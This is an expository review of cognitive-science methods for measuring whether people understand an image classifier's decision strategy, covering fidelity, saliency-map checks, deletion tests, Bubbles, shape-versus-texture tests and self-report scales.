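# Measuring whether people understand how an image classifier decides: methods from cognitive science

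## What it means to understand a classifier's strategy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf" or "husky". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights using pictures that people have labelled, and nobody writes down the rule that the network follows. Its developers can count how often it gives the right label, but they cannot learn from that count which parts of a picture produced the label. A right label can come from a feature that has nothing to do with the animal.

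Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to make such programs understandable to the people who build, check or use them. Whether they succeed depends partly on those people, so psychologists and cognitive modellers have contributed methods from their own fields, including interviews, prediction tasks, eye tracking and mathematical models of belief.

### A classifier that relied on snow

The best-known example is a deliberately flawed classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photos through Inception, a network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, and fitted a logistic regression to the output of one of its early layers. Logistic regression is a simple statistical model that adds up weighted evidence for one label or the other. On 60 further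 photos, the classifier returned "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Snow is a spurious cue here: a feature that goes with a label in the training pictures but does not define it. The classifier's *strategy* is the set of image features it relies on and the way it combines them to choose a label. We can state the strategy in one sentence in this case because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built it into the classifier. For an ordinary network, researchers must find the strategy by experiment before they can test whether anyone understands it.

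### What people see when they get an explanation

In this literature, an explanation is anything a researcher shows a person to reveal why the classifier gave an output. The most common kind for images is the saliency map, a heat map over the picture that marks the pixels said to have mattered. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (Räz and Beisbart, 2022) describes a version that records how much a slight change to each part of the picture would change the output. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which works with patches of similar pixels. It greys out random sets of patches, estimates from the changes in output how much each patch contributed, and displays the patches that favoured the label.

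Example-based explanations are pictures from the training set. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people two pictures from each of two categories. They chose pictures that would probably lead a simulated learner to the classifier's label.

Concept-based explanations name things that people have words for, such as "snow" or "pointed ears". The argument for them is that saliency maps are ambiguous, which *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* illustrates with a photo of a red sports car. Even if a map highlights the car, the viewer cannot tell whether the output depended on its being a car, being red or being sporty.

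A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if there had been grass under this husky, the label would have been "husky".

Any of these can be wrong about the classifier. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for at least local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. They add that a feature can matter near one picture but hardly matter overall. Räz and Beisbart apply this point to saliency maps in general, arguing that inferring a network's overall behaviour from maps of single pictures might require a huge number of maps.

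Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a classifier, so researchers can study it without human participants. But Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that an explanation's success also depends on what a person concludes from it. For example, if a classifier relies on the snow around a husky's legs, a faithful map would highlight that snow, but a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the legs.

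### Three labels for one picture

The viewer's conclusion is part of a *mental model*. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for a user's understanding of the AI system. For measurement, it is more useful to define a mental model as a person's beliefs about how the classifier works, which they can use to predict what it will do.

A mental model of a classifier is easy to confuse with two other things. Write *f*(*x*) for the label that the classifier gives to picture *x*, *h*(*x*) for the label that the person would give, and *g*(*x*) for the label that the person expects from the classifier. The mental model produces *g*. Now take somebody who can tell wolves from huskies and who assumes that the classifier goes by the animal, as they do themselves:

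| Photo | Person's own label, *h* | Label the person expects, *g* | Classifier's label, *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Wolf on grass | wolf | wolf | husky |
| Husky on snow | husky | husky | wolf |
| Husky on grass | husky | husky | husky |

This person identifies every animal correctly but is wrong about the classifier, and the wolf on snow and the husky on grass do not reveal the error. The assumption that *g* equals *h* is called belief projection. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people start from this assumption when they have no explanation, much as they assume that a stranger's preferences resemble their own.

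An explanation can also change *h*, whether or not it is meant to. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish auditing from collaborating. An auditor already knows the right labels and needs an accurate *g*. A doctor working with a classifier that reads scans better than they do also wants a better *h*. The two kinds of belief can influence each other. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* describes experiments in which explanations of an AI's salary predictions raised people's estimates of what causes higher salaries in the world. So a study that only asks people to label pictures, or what they believe about the subject matter, does not measure their understanding of the classifier.

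### Understanding as agreement

Researchers do not agree on what understanding is. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), an attempt to list the requirements for self-explaining systems, finds no uniform definition. Two proposed definitions are precise enough to base an experiment on.

The simpler one comes from the 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues. They formalise understanding as congruence between the AI's input-output mapping and the person's mental model of that mapping, which in the notation above means that *g* agrees with *f*. A good explanation shifts *g* towards *f*. The corresponding measure is *fidelity*, the share of a person's predictions that match the classifier's outputs:

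fidelity = (number of pictures for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) ÷ (number of pictures shown)

The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. Someone who expects "wolf" for the husky on snow has made a correct prediction. (The vocabulary is not settled. Ribeiro and colleagues write "local fidelity" for what is here called local faithfulness, so a paper that reports high fidelity may not have tested any people.)

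In the study with example pictures, Yang and colleagues calculate what three idealised participants would score when choosing between two labels. A participant who guesses would score 50%, and one with a perfect model of the classifier would score 100%. The third participant knows every correct label and projects that knowledge onto the classifier, so they predict all of its correct outputs and none of its mistakes. This participant would score 33%, because the test set held twice as many mistakes as correct outputs.

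The figure depends heavily on that mix. Ribeiro and colleagues showed their participants ten photos, two of which the classifier had mislabelled. They did not ask for predictions, but if they had, a participant who projected would have scored 80% with the same false belief. A fidelity score therefore means little unless we know how often the classifier was wrong on the test pictures and what a person who projects would have scored. Yang and colleagues make a related point about testing explanations in their 2021 framework paper. An explanation cannot show a benefit where people already hold the correct belief, so the test has to include cases in which they are mistaken.

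Another difficulty for the agreement account is that nobody can check the whole mapping. Even for black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, Räz and Beisbart count about 10^236 possible inputs. An experiment samples a few dozen, so people with different mental models can make the same predictions for all of them. If one participant thinks the husky classifier responds to snow and another thinks it responds to anything pale in the lower part of the picture, their predictions will match until they see a husky on white sand.

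### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, start from what a person who understands can do. They survey philosophy, psychology, education and computer science and arrive at six clusters of abilities. Their own example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the clusters carry over to the huskies:

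- *Recognising* is grasping what a piece of information stands for, for instance that a bright area on a saliency map marks influential pixels.
- *Assessing* is judging whether some aspect of the system is adequate. Here that means seeing that snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf.
- *Predicting* is anticipating the output for a given input.
- *Intervening* is acting on the system to reach a goal, either through the input (crop out the snow) or through the system itself (retrain it with wolves on grass).
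- *Explaining* is giving the causes of an output, or describing how the parts of the system work together.
- *Designing* is specifying the components of a system that would do the job, and how they fit together.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, though the order is not strict. A person who knows nothing about where wolves live might correctly explain that the classifier relies on snow but see nothing wrong with that.

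This account implies that a researcher measuring understanding should decide which ability matters for their purpose and then set a task that exercises it. Speith and colleagues find such tasks in existing studies for most of the clusters. Participants have chosen between classifiers with different strategies (assessing), worked out the output of a decision tree (predicting), and identified which input values would have to change to alter a classification (intervening). Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tests designing.

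One objection, which the philosopher Maya Krishnan raises about interpretability, is that abilities are only a consequence of understanding. Somebody may grasp how a classifier works but lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues largely concede this. They offer a concept for research to use and leave open what understanding ultimately consists in. A more serious problem for experimenters is that people can perform well without understanding. Participants can parrot an explanation, or guess well by luck when there are only two possible labels. Speith and colleagues therefore propose stricter tests, in which participants have to reformulate the explanation or make predictions for a range of altered cases. They argue that the same requirement should rule out self-reports, which cannot distinguish feeling that one understands from having the abilities.

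Both accounts treat prediction as part of understanding, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Speith and colleagues note that a person can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing how one leads to the other. On the agreement account, this person understands the classifier to the extent that their predictions are correct. On the abilities account, they have only one of several abilities and may be unable to repair the classifier. Many experimenters measure only prediction, for practical reasons. For example, *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) distinguishes functional understanding, which lets a person operate a system, from structural understanding of how it works, and measures the functional kind through prediction because it is generally easier to measure. This is reasonable as long as readers don't take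 the results as evidence that participants could name the features the classifier uses.

### From explanation to performance

People usually want to understand a classifier so that they can do something else, such as catch its errors or know when to overrule it. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that an explanation leads a person to form or revise a mental model, and that a good mental model then leads to better performance with the system and appropriate trust in it. Each of these steps can fail.

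They also split the first step in two. Independent researchers judge the *goodness* of an explanation by criteria such as clarity and precision. *Satisfaction* is how well users feel they understand the system. Neither measures the mental model. Performance is also an unreliable measure of it, because a person who accepts every output of a highly accurate classifier will do well without understanding how it works.

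In *Roadmap of Designing Cognitive Metrics for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Hsiao, Yang and colleagues (2021) expanded the chain into seven "cognitive metrics" and graded how well different kinds of evidence suit each one. The right-hand column gives their grades for people's own judgements and reports.

| Metric | Place in the chain | Grade for self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Explanation | good |
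| User satisfaction | Explanation | good |
| Curiosity and attention | Influences the forming of the mental model, and later performance | good |
| Trust and reliance | Influences the forming of the mental model, and later performance | good |
| User understanding | Mental model | acceptable |
| Performance and productivity | Performance | not recommended |
| Controllability and interactivity | Performance | good |

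Understanding is the only metric for which self-report gets the lowest passing grade. Objective measures, such as a knowledge test or a prediction task, rate as good. Cognitive models, which break behaviour down into the mental processes behind it, get the top grade. So do measures that researchers repeat over time, because a person's mental model changes with experience of the system.

Hsiao and colleagues give two reasons for preferring objective measures. People adjust their answers to make themselves look good, and they cannot introspect on much of their mental activity because they are unaware of it. They illustrate the second reason with blindsight, in which patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but guess the location of objects there better than chance. They also cite personality research in which self-descriptions and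 behaviour correlated only modestly, at .25 for neuroticism and .31 for extraversion.

None of this evidence concerns classifiers, and the grades are recommendations that Hsiao and colleagues did not test in an experiment. The evidence does show that people's reports can differ from their behaviour. Speith and colleagues cite a closer parallel. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people who had to explain everyday objects had been systematically overconfident about how well they understood them. If this happens with familiar objects, people's confidence that they understand a neural network deserves little weight. Self-report is still useful because it shows directly whether people feel that they understand, which a test score cannot do, and a gap between that feeling and the score is worth knowing about.

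### Features, single pictures and the whole system

An objective test has to specify what kind of understanding it measures, because people can understand a classifier at different levels. Feature-level understanding is knowing which features matter, for example that the classifier relies on snow and ignores fur. Instance-level understanding is knowing what the classifier will do with a particular picture. System-level understanding is knowing how well it performs overall, for example that it will do badly on pictures taken at a zoo in July, when there is no snow.

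People can have one kind of understanding without the others. Someone who has read only an accuracy figure doesn't know that the classifier relies on snow, and someone who does know may still be unsure what happens when a photo contains only a small patch of it. Hsiao and colleagues use different categories: global understanding (how the system works in general), local understanding (why it made a specific decision) and functional understanding (what it does and what it is for). Local understanding requires knowing the reason for a decision, whereas instance-level understanding requires only predicting the decision correctly, so results for the two are not interchangeable.

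In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two tasks that are now in common use. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. This tests instance-level understanding, and its score is called fidelity. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and reasons about changes to the input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person says what would have to change to produce a different output. In a common variant, used by Lage and colleagues and described in the 2021 framework paper by Yang and colleagues, the person judges whether a given change to one feature would alter the classification.

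A researcher can show people the photo of a husky on snow that the classifier labelled "wolf", then ask whether the label would change if grass replaced the snow and whether it would change if a real wolf replaced the husky. A person who answers yes to the first question and no to the second has separated the effect of the background from that of the animal, which brings the task close to feature-level understanding. To mark the answers, the researcher has to edit the photo and run the classifier on the result, and a clumsy edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the snow.

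## Finding out what the classifier actually does

How much a researcher needs to know about the classifier depends on the task. A list of its outputs is enough to score participants' predictions, but checking an explanation such as "it goes by the snow" requires evidence of how the classifier decides.

### The record of outputs

For forward simulation, the researcher runs the classifier on every test picture and stores the labels. These labels are a reliable standard as long as nobody retrains the network or changes how it crops the pictures. They reveal little about the classifier's strategy, though, because different strategies can produce the same labels. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person and a network that both label a picture "horse", but the network has learned to rely on a watermark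 that happened to appear on the horse pictures in its database.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found a similar gap between two networks. Both are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and pass information between them through attention. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, one labels 76.35% correctly and the other 74.96%. The study tested them on visual anagrams, which are sets of sixteen square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so the pieces alone are not enough. The network that had learned from category labels got 23.61% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, which had learned to match pictures with text, got 77.78%. Nobody could have guessed from the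 ImageNet accuracies how differently the two networks use the arrangement of parts, though similar accuracy doesn't mean that they gave every photo the same label.

To tell strategies apart, researchers need pictures for which the strategies lead to different labels.

### Planted cues

The most direct way to know a classifier's strategy is to build it in, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with snow. In *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms*, Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues (2023) pasted a green rectangle into the bottom right corner of half their pictures of traffic signs and trained networks to tell these pictures from the rest. The networks reached over 99% accuracy, and they must have used the rectangle because the signs carried no information about the label.

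Planting a cue in the training data usually doesn't guarantee that the classifier will use it. If every wolf in the training set stands on snow, both the animal and the snow predict the label, and a network can reach perfect accuracy using either or a mixture of the two. The researcher has to test them separately, ideally with pairs of photos that differ only in the background. If the classifier's label changes with the background in 95 of 100 pairs, it is fair to mark "it looks at the snow" as correct. If the label changes in only 60, that answer is only partly right.

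Even when the network must be using the cue, it could be responding to the rectangle's colour, edges or position. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues never shifted or flipped the training pictures, because they wanted the network to learn the rectangle's exact position. When they later enlarged or moved the rectangle, some saliency methods kept highlighting the original spot while others followed the rectangle. The researchers judged the methods that kept highlighting the original spot to be more accurate. This assumes that the network had learned the position. If it had learned the colour green instead, the maps that followed the rectangle would be the accurate ones.

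### Synthetic images

In ordinary photos, attributes go together: snow comes with pale light, and wolves come with forests. A program that generates images can break these links. The researcher changes one attribute, keeps the rest fixed and records whether the output changes. (Sixt and colleagues used a generator to test whether users could tell which attributes mattered.)

Daube and colleagues varied many attributes at random instead. Their generator builds faces from separate settings for 3D shape and surface texture. Fourteen people each completed 1,800 trials, picking which of six random faces most resembled a particular colleague of theirs and rating the resemblance. The researchers ran the same faces through five neural networks and used the networks' internal activity to predict the ratings. Only the shape settings predicted people's ratings. The better a network's predictions were,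 the more they overlapped with predictions from shape, which suggests that the best networks and the people used the same features. However, a simple statistical compression of the raw pixels did almost as well as the best network, so predicting people's ratings is weak evidence of a human-like mechanism.

Researchers can use a generator to test only the attributes it has settings for. If a network responds to a flaw in the rendering, changing the settings won't reveal it. A strategy that holds for rendered faces also might not hold for photographs.

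### Why a saliency map cannot be the standard

Marking people's answers against a saliency map of the classifier would be much easier, but one problem is that saliency methods disagree. Kashef Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024), in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, compared ten methods and report that they produce significantly different maps. If one map highlights the snow and another the husky's legs, a researcher who uses either as the answer key is measuring agreement with a saliency method rather than understanding of the classifier.

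A more basic problem is that a map may barely depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of what it relies on should change. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

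Plain gradient maps, which record how much the output would change with each pixel, changed in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, hardly changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without access to any classifier. With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. Someone checking by eye could easily mistake a map of a randomised network for a sensible explanation.

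*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts the principle but disputes the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. In a picture with one object, maps of a trained and a random network may look alike because there is little else to highlight. The experiments therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to label the digit and another to label the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

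Szczepankiewicz and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did well. For a rectangle of *p* pixels, they calculated the share of each map's *p* brightest pixels that fell inside it. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.87 for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. But the ranking of methods changed with the pictures. Plain gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM (0.53 to 0.31) on cartoon characters whose eye colour decided the label. Grad-CAM scored higher (0.65 to 0.55) on ImageNet photos, where the target was the outline of the whole object. The researchers distrust the ImageNet result, since a network might recognise a frog by its legs or by something in the background.

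The same doubt applies whenever a human outline is the standard. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures alignment with human annotations separately from faithfulness to the network. Its ground truth for pet photos is the animal's outline, so a perfectly faithful map of the husky classifier would highlight the snow and score close to zero on alignment.

Researchers still use the randomisation check on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the built-in maps of one vision transformer changed substantially when its weights were randomised. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

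### Deleting and restoring pixels

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two ways to test a map without human annotation. In the *deletion* test, a program removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and tracks the probability of the original label. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. The *insertion* test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so higher is better.

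In an invented example, a classifier labels a photo of a husky on snow "wolf" with probability 0.90. We divide the photo into four equal parts: snow, head, body and trees. A "snow map" ranks them in that order, and an "animal map" ranks them head, body, snow, trees. We delete one part at a time, filling it first with black and then with white.

| Share deleted | Snow map, black | Animal map, black | Snow map, white | Animal map, white |
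|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ¼ | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ¾ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Area** | **0.33** | **0.60** | **0.89** | **0.84** |

To get the area, we average the probabilities at the start and end of each step, add up the averages and multiply by the step width. For the snow map with black filler:

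0.25 × (0.60 + 0.275 + 0.225 + 0.20) = 0.325

With black filler, the snow map does clearly better than the animal map, as it should. With white filler, the animal map does better, because this classifier responds to a white patch at the bottom of the photo as it does to snow, so replacing the snow with white leaves the evidence for "wolf" in place.

Real fillers cause the same trouble. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval region on a plain canvas as "balloon". They used a blurred canvas for insertion, which avoids sharp edges, but a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photos, using fillers that included noise, single colours and local averages.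 The methods' ranking depended heavily on the filler for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

They also proved that the problem arises even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero removes *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ from the output, so the best deletion order depends on the product of weight and pixel value. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the output by *w*ᵢ times the noise, so the best order depends on the weight alone. Different saliency methods compute these two quantities, and each is optimal for the corresponding filler, zero or noise.

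Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score builds up while the pictures are still very unlike anything in the training data. Among the fillers they tested, those that removed more information also produced pictures less like the training data. One response, proposed by Sara Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the highly ranked pixels from the training pictures and retrain. The resulting network has been trained on pictures containing the filler, but it is a new network and may have learned a different strategy.

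Other choices matter besides the filler. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the size of the deleted regions and whether the curve follows the predicted class or the true one. If a classifier labels a husky "wolf", the curve has to follow "wolf" to help explain why the classifier chose that label. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing scores.

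The tests can also be used on vision-language models, which answer in text and so have no single class probability to track. *Saliency-R1* (2026) deletes or restores 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, then measures the likelihood that the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigns to its original answer.

A deletion score rates a map but doesn't measure whether the map helps people. The individual deletion steps are more useful than the score for marking people's answers. If covering the snow changes the label but covering the head does not, and the result is the same with several fillers, the researcher has good evidence that this output depended on the snow.

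### Showing only fragments

Psychologists faced the same problem with human observers, who often cannot say what they rely on. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) presented a technique that reveals random fragments of a picture and records which ones lead to correct answers. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) applied it to 45 students and ten faces. One group named the person, another judged whether the face was male or female, and another judged whether it was expressive. On each trial, a grey mask with randomly placed round windows covered the face, and the program adjusted the number of windows to keep participants at 75% correct.

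The researchers then calculated, for each location, the proportion of correct answers when it was visible. If every location were equally useful, this proportion would be 0.75 everywhere, so a significantly higher value marks a region that helped. People's strategy depended on the task as well as the picture. They used the eyes, mouth and chin to identify a face, but mainly the mouth to judge its expression. They needed 33 windows on average for identity and only 15 for expression.

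The procedure also works on a classifier, and *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* describes its use on a network that recognises facial emotions. RISE, the saliency method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside their tests, works in nearly the same way. It rates each pixel by the classifier's average confidence over the random masks that leave that pixel visible. To study errors as well as successes, a researcher should count how often a fragment leads to the label "wolf", whether or not that label is correct.

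Murray and Gold (2004) dispute that a Bubbles image completely reveals what an observer looks for. They analyze linear observers and argue that users of the method need to extend the analysis to more complex ones. This matters for neural networks, which are not linear. If a classifier needs both snow and pointed ears, few random masks will show the two together, and the averages will not reveal that it needs both.

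### Setting shape against texture

Another method from vision science gives a picture two right answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed them to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs), and computed

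shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The researchers then trained the same architecture on ImageNet photos repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, and its shape bias rose to 81%. A network's strategy therefore depends on how it was trained and cannot be inferred from its architecture alone.

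Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question what the score measures. They point out that the repainting also spread the texture over the background, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. They also argue that a network may prefer the more conspicuous cue when cues conflict without depending on it in ordinary photos. They instead weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. The table shows this as a percentage of the original accuracy after they shuffled the picture in a 6 × 6 grid (which breaks up local shape), smoothed away fine texture, or removed colour.

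| | Shuffled | Smoothed | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 76 | 95 | 98 |

On this evidence, the basic ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape, while CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, comes closest to people. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulations are imperfect, since smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds artificial block edges. Because the two tests disagree, a participant who says that ResNet-50 relies on texture would be right by the conflict test but largely wrong by the suppression test.

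*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further faults in the cue-conflict test. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The original scoring also considers only a few of the labels a network can give. When Kim and colleagues allowed all labels, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of the outputs matched neither. Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate, clearly recognisable pictures and scores how highly the network ranks the correct label for each. By this measure, ResNet-50 has almost no preference for either, and three versions of OpenCLIP prefer shape. The old test found a significant preference in only one of those three.

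*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that standard vision encoders relied mainly on texture in conflict images, but that guidance from language during training shifted them markedly towards shape. But "shape" can mean several things. Doshi and colleagues found that training on repainted photos raised shape bias while barely improving performance on the anagrams, which require a model to use the overall arrangement of parts.

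Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in the middle layers of a transformer called DINOv2. Its anagram score dropped sharply when patches could attend only to patches at most two steps away, but hardly changed when they could attend only to patches further away. This is direct evidence that the network's success depends on combining distant parts.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It reports that simple classifiers, called probes, could separate objects from their backgrounds using the internal activity of recent transformers, and that randomising the textures did not affect this for several models. The transformers must therefore represent shape, but a probe cannot show that their labels depend on it.

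## Asking people what they think the classifier does

Once researchers know how a classifier decides, the simplest way to find out whether someone else knows is to ask. They can ask people to rate their understanding, describe how the classifier works, or comment aloud while using it. Researchers can check the descriptions and comments against how the classifier actually decides, but they can't check a rating this way because it makes no claims about how the classifier works. People asked "why is this a wolf?" will talk about wolves, so researchers have to ask why the classifier labelled it a wolf to learn about their mental model of the classifier.

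### Rating scales

Hoffman and colleagues developed the best-known questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, for people who have just worked with an AI system and its explanations. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a user study, reprints the eight statements its participants rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four are about whether the explanations helped the person understand how the model works and were satisfactory, detailed enough and complete. The other four are about whether the explanations showed the person how to use the model and how accurate it is, served the person's goals, and helped the person judge when to trust the model.

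A high total means that a person feels well informed. Someone wrongly convinced that the husky classifier relies on pointed ears could still strongly agree with all eight statements.

The evidence that the scale works is thin. Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine statements and showed them to 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. These judges marked each statement as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The researchers converted the marks to a content validity ratio, which runs from −1 to +1 and is above zero when more than half the judges approve. It averaged 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among judges with PhDs, below the 0.50 threshold the researchers cite. They also counted "useful but not essential" as approval, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant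 details, because many judges found it confusing.

They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 but don't say whose answers they used to calculate it. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a questionnaire's items, with a maximum of 1. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a lower but adequate 0.746 for participants who used the scale to rate explanations.

Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers from their own institute rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation, some of which had deliberately been made sparse and partly wrong. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but with so few raters its p-value (p < .08) missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. (Eight statements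 scored from 1 to 5 add up to at most 40, so the raters probably used a different version of the scale.) The researchers concluded that the scale is valid. At most, the test suggests that people can tell a careful explanation from a sloppy one. It did not check whether people who gave higher ratings better understood what was being explained.

People also may not distinguish satisfaction from related feelings. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, found that ratings of satisfaction, trust, understandability and decision support overlapped too much to count as separate measures. This is consistent with a halo effect, in which a general liking for a system influences every answer. The study did not use Hoffman's scale, but that scale probably has the same problem because it adds ratings of understanding, satisfaction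 and trust into one total.

Satisfaction ratings are still common. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) quotes a review that found them in much of the literature, and argues that tests of a person's mental model are less subjective and easier to compare across studies.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to rate their understanding too highly. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the overconfidence they had found about everyday objects. Participants rated how well they understood an object such as a crossbow, explained how it works, and then rated their understanding again. Later they answered a diagnostic question and read an expert's account. Ratings consistently fell once people had to explain or apply what they knew. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capitals, procedures such as baking,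 or the plots of films.

One suggested cause is that people can name the main parts of a device and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A saliency map might encourage the same mistake. A viewer who recognises the highlighted patch as snow may feel they know what the network does with it.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Their classifier worked on loan requests rather than images. It predicted the risk that a borrower would default from seven facts about each request, such as credit history and number of dependents. The explanations used red and blue shading to show how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part over video calls with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online without one.

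Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers defined 1 as being able to name the facts the model uses, 4 as knowing their relative importance, and 7 as knowing the effect of each value and how the facts interact. The table gives the mean rating after each stage.

| Stage just completed | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring predictions without explanations | (not included) | 4.33 |
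| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing 50 to 100 words on how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings at first, but by the end the ratings were lower than before the group had seen any explanation. From the second stage to the last, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the online ones lowered their rating. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers on the eight questions, and the online group averaged 2.66. Both scores are better than the 1.86 expected from guessing, but they hardly match a self-rating above 4.

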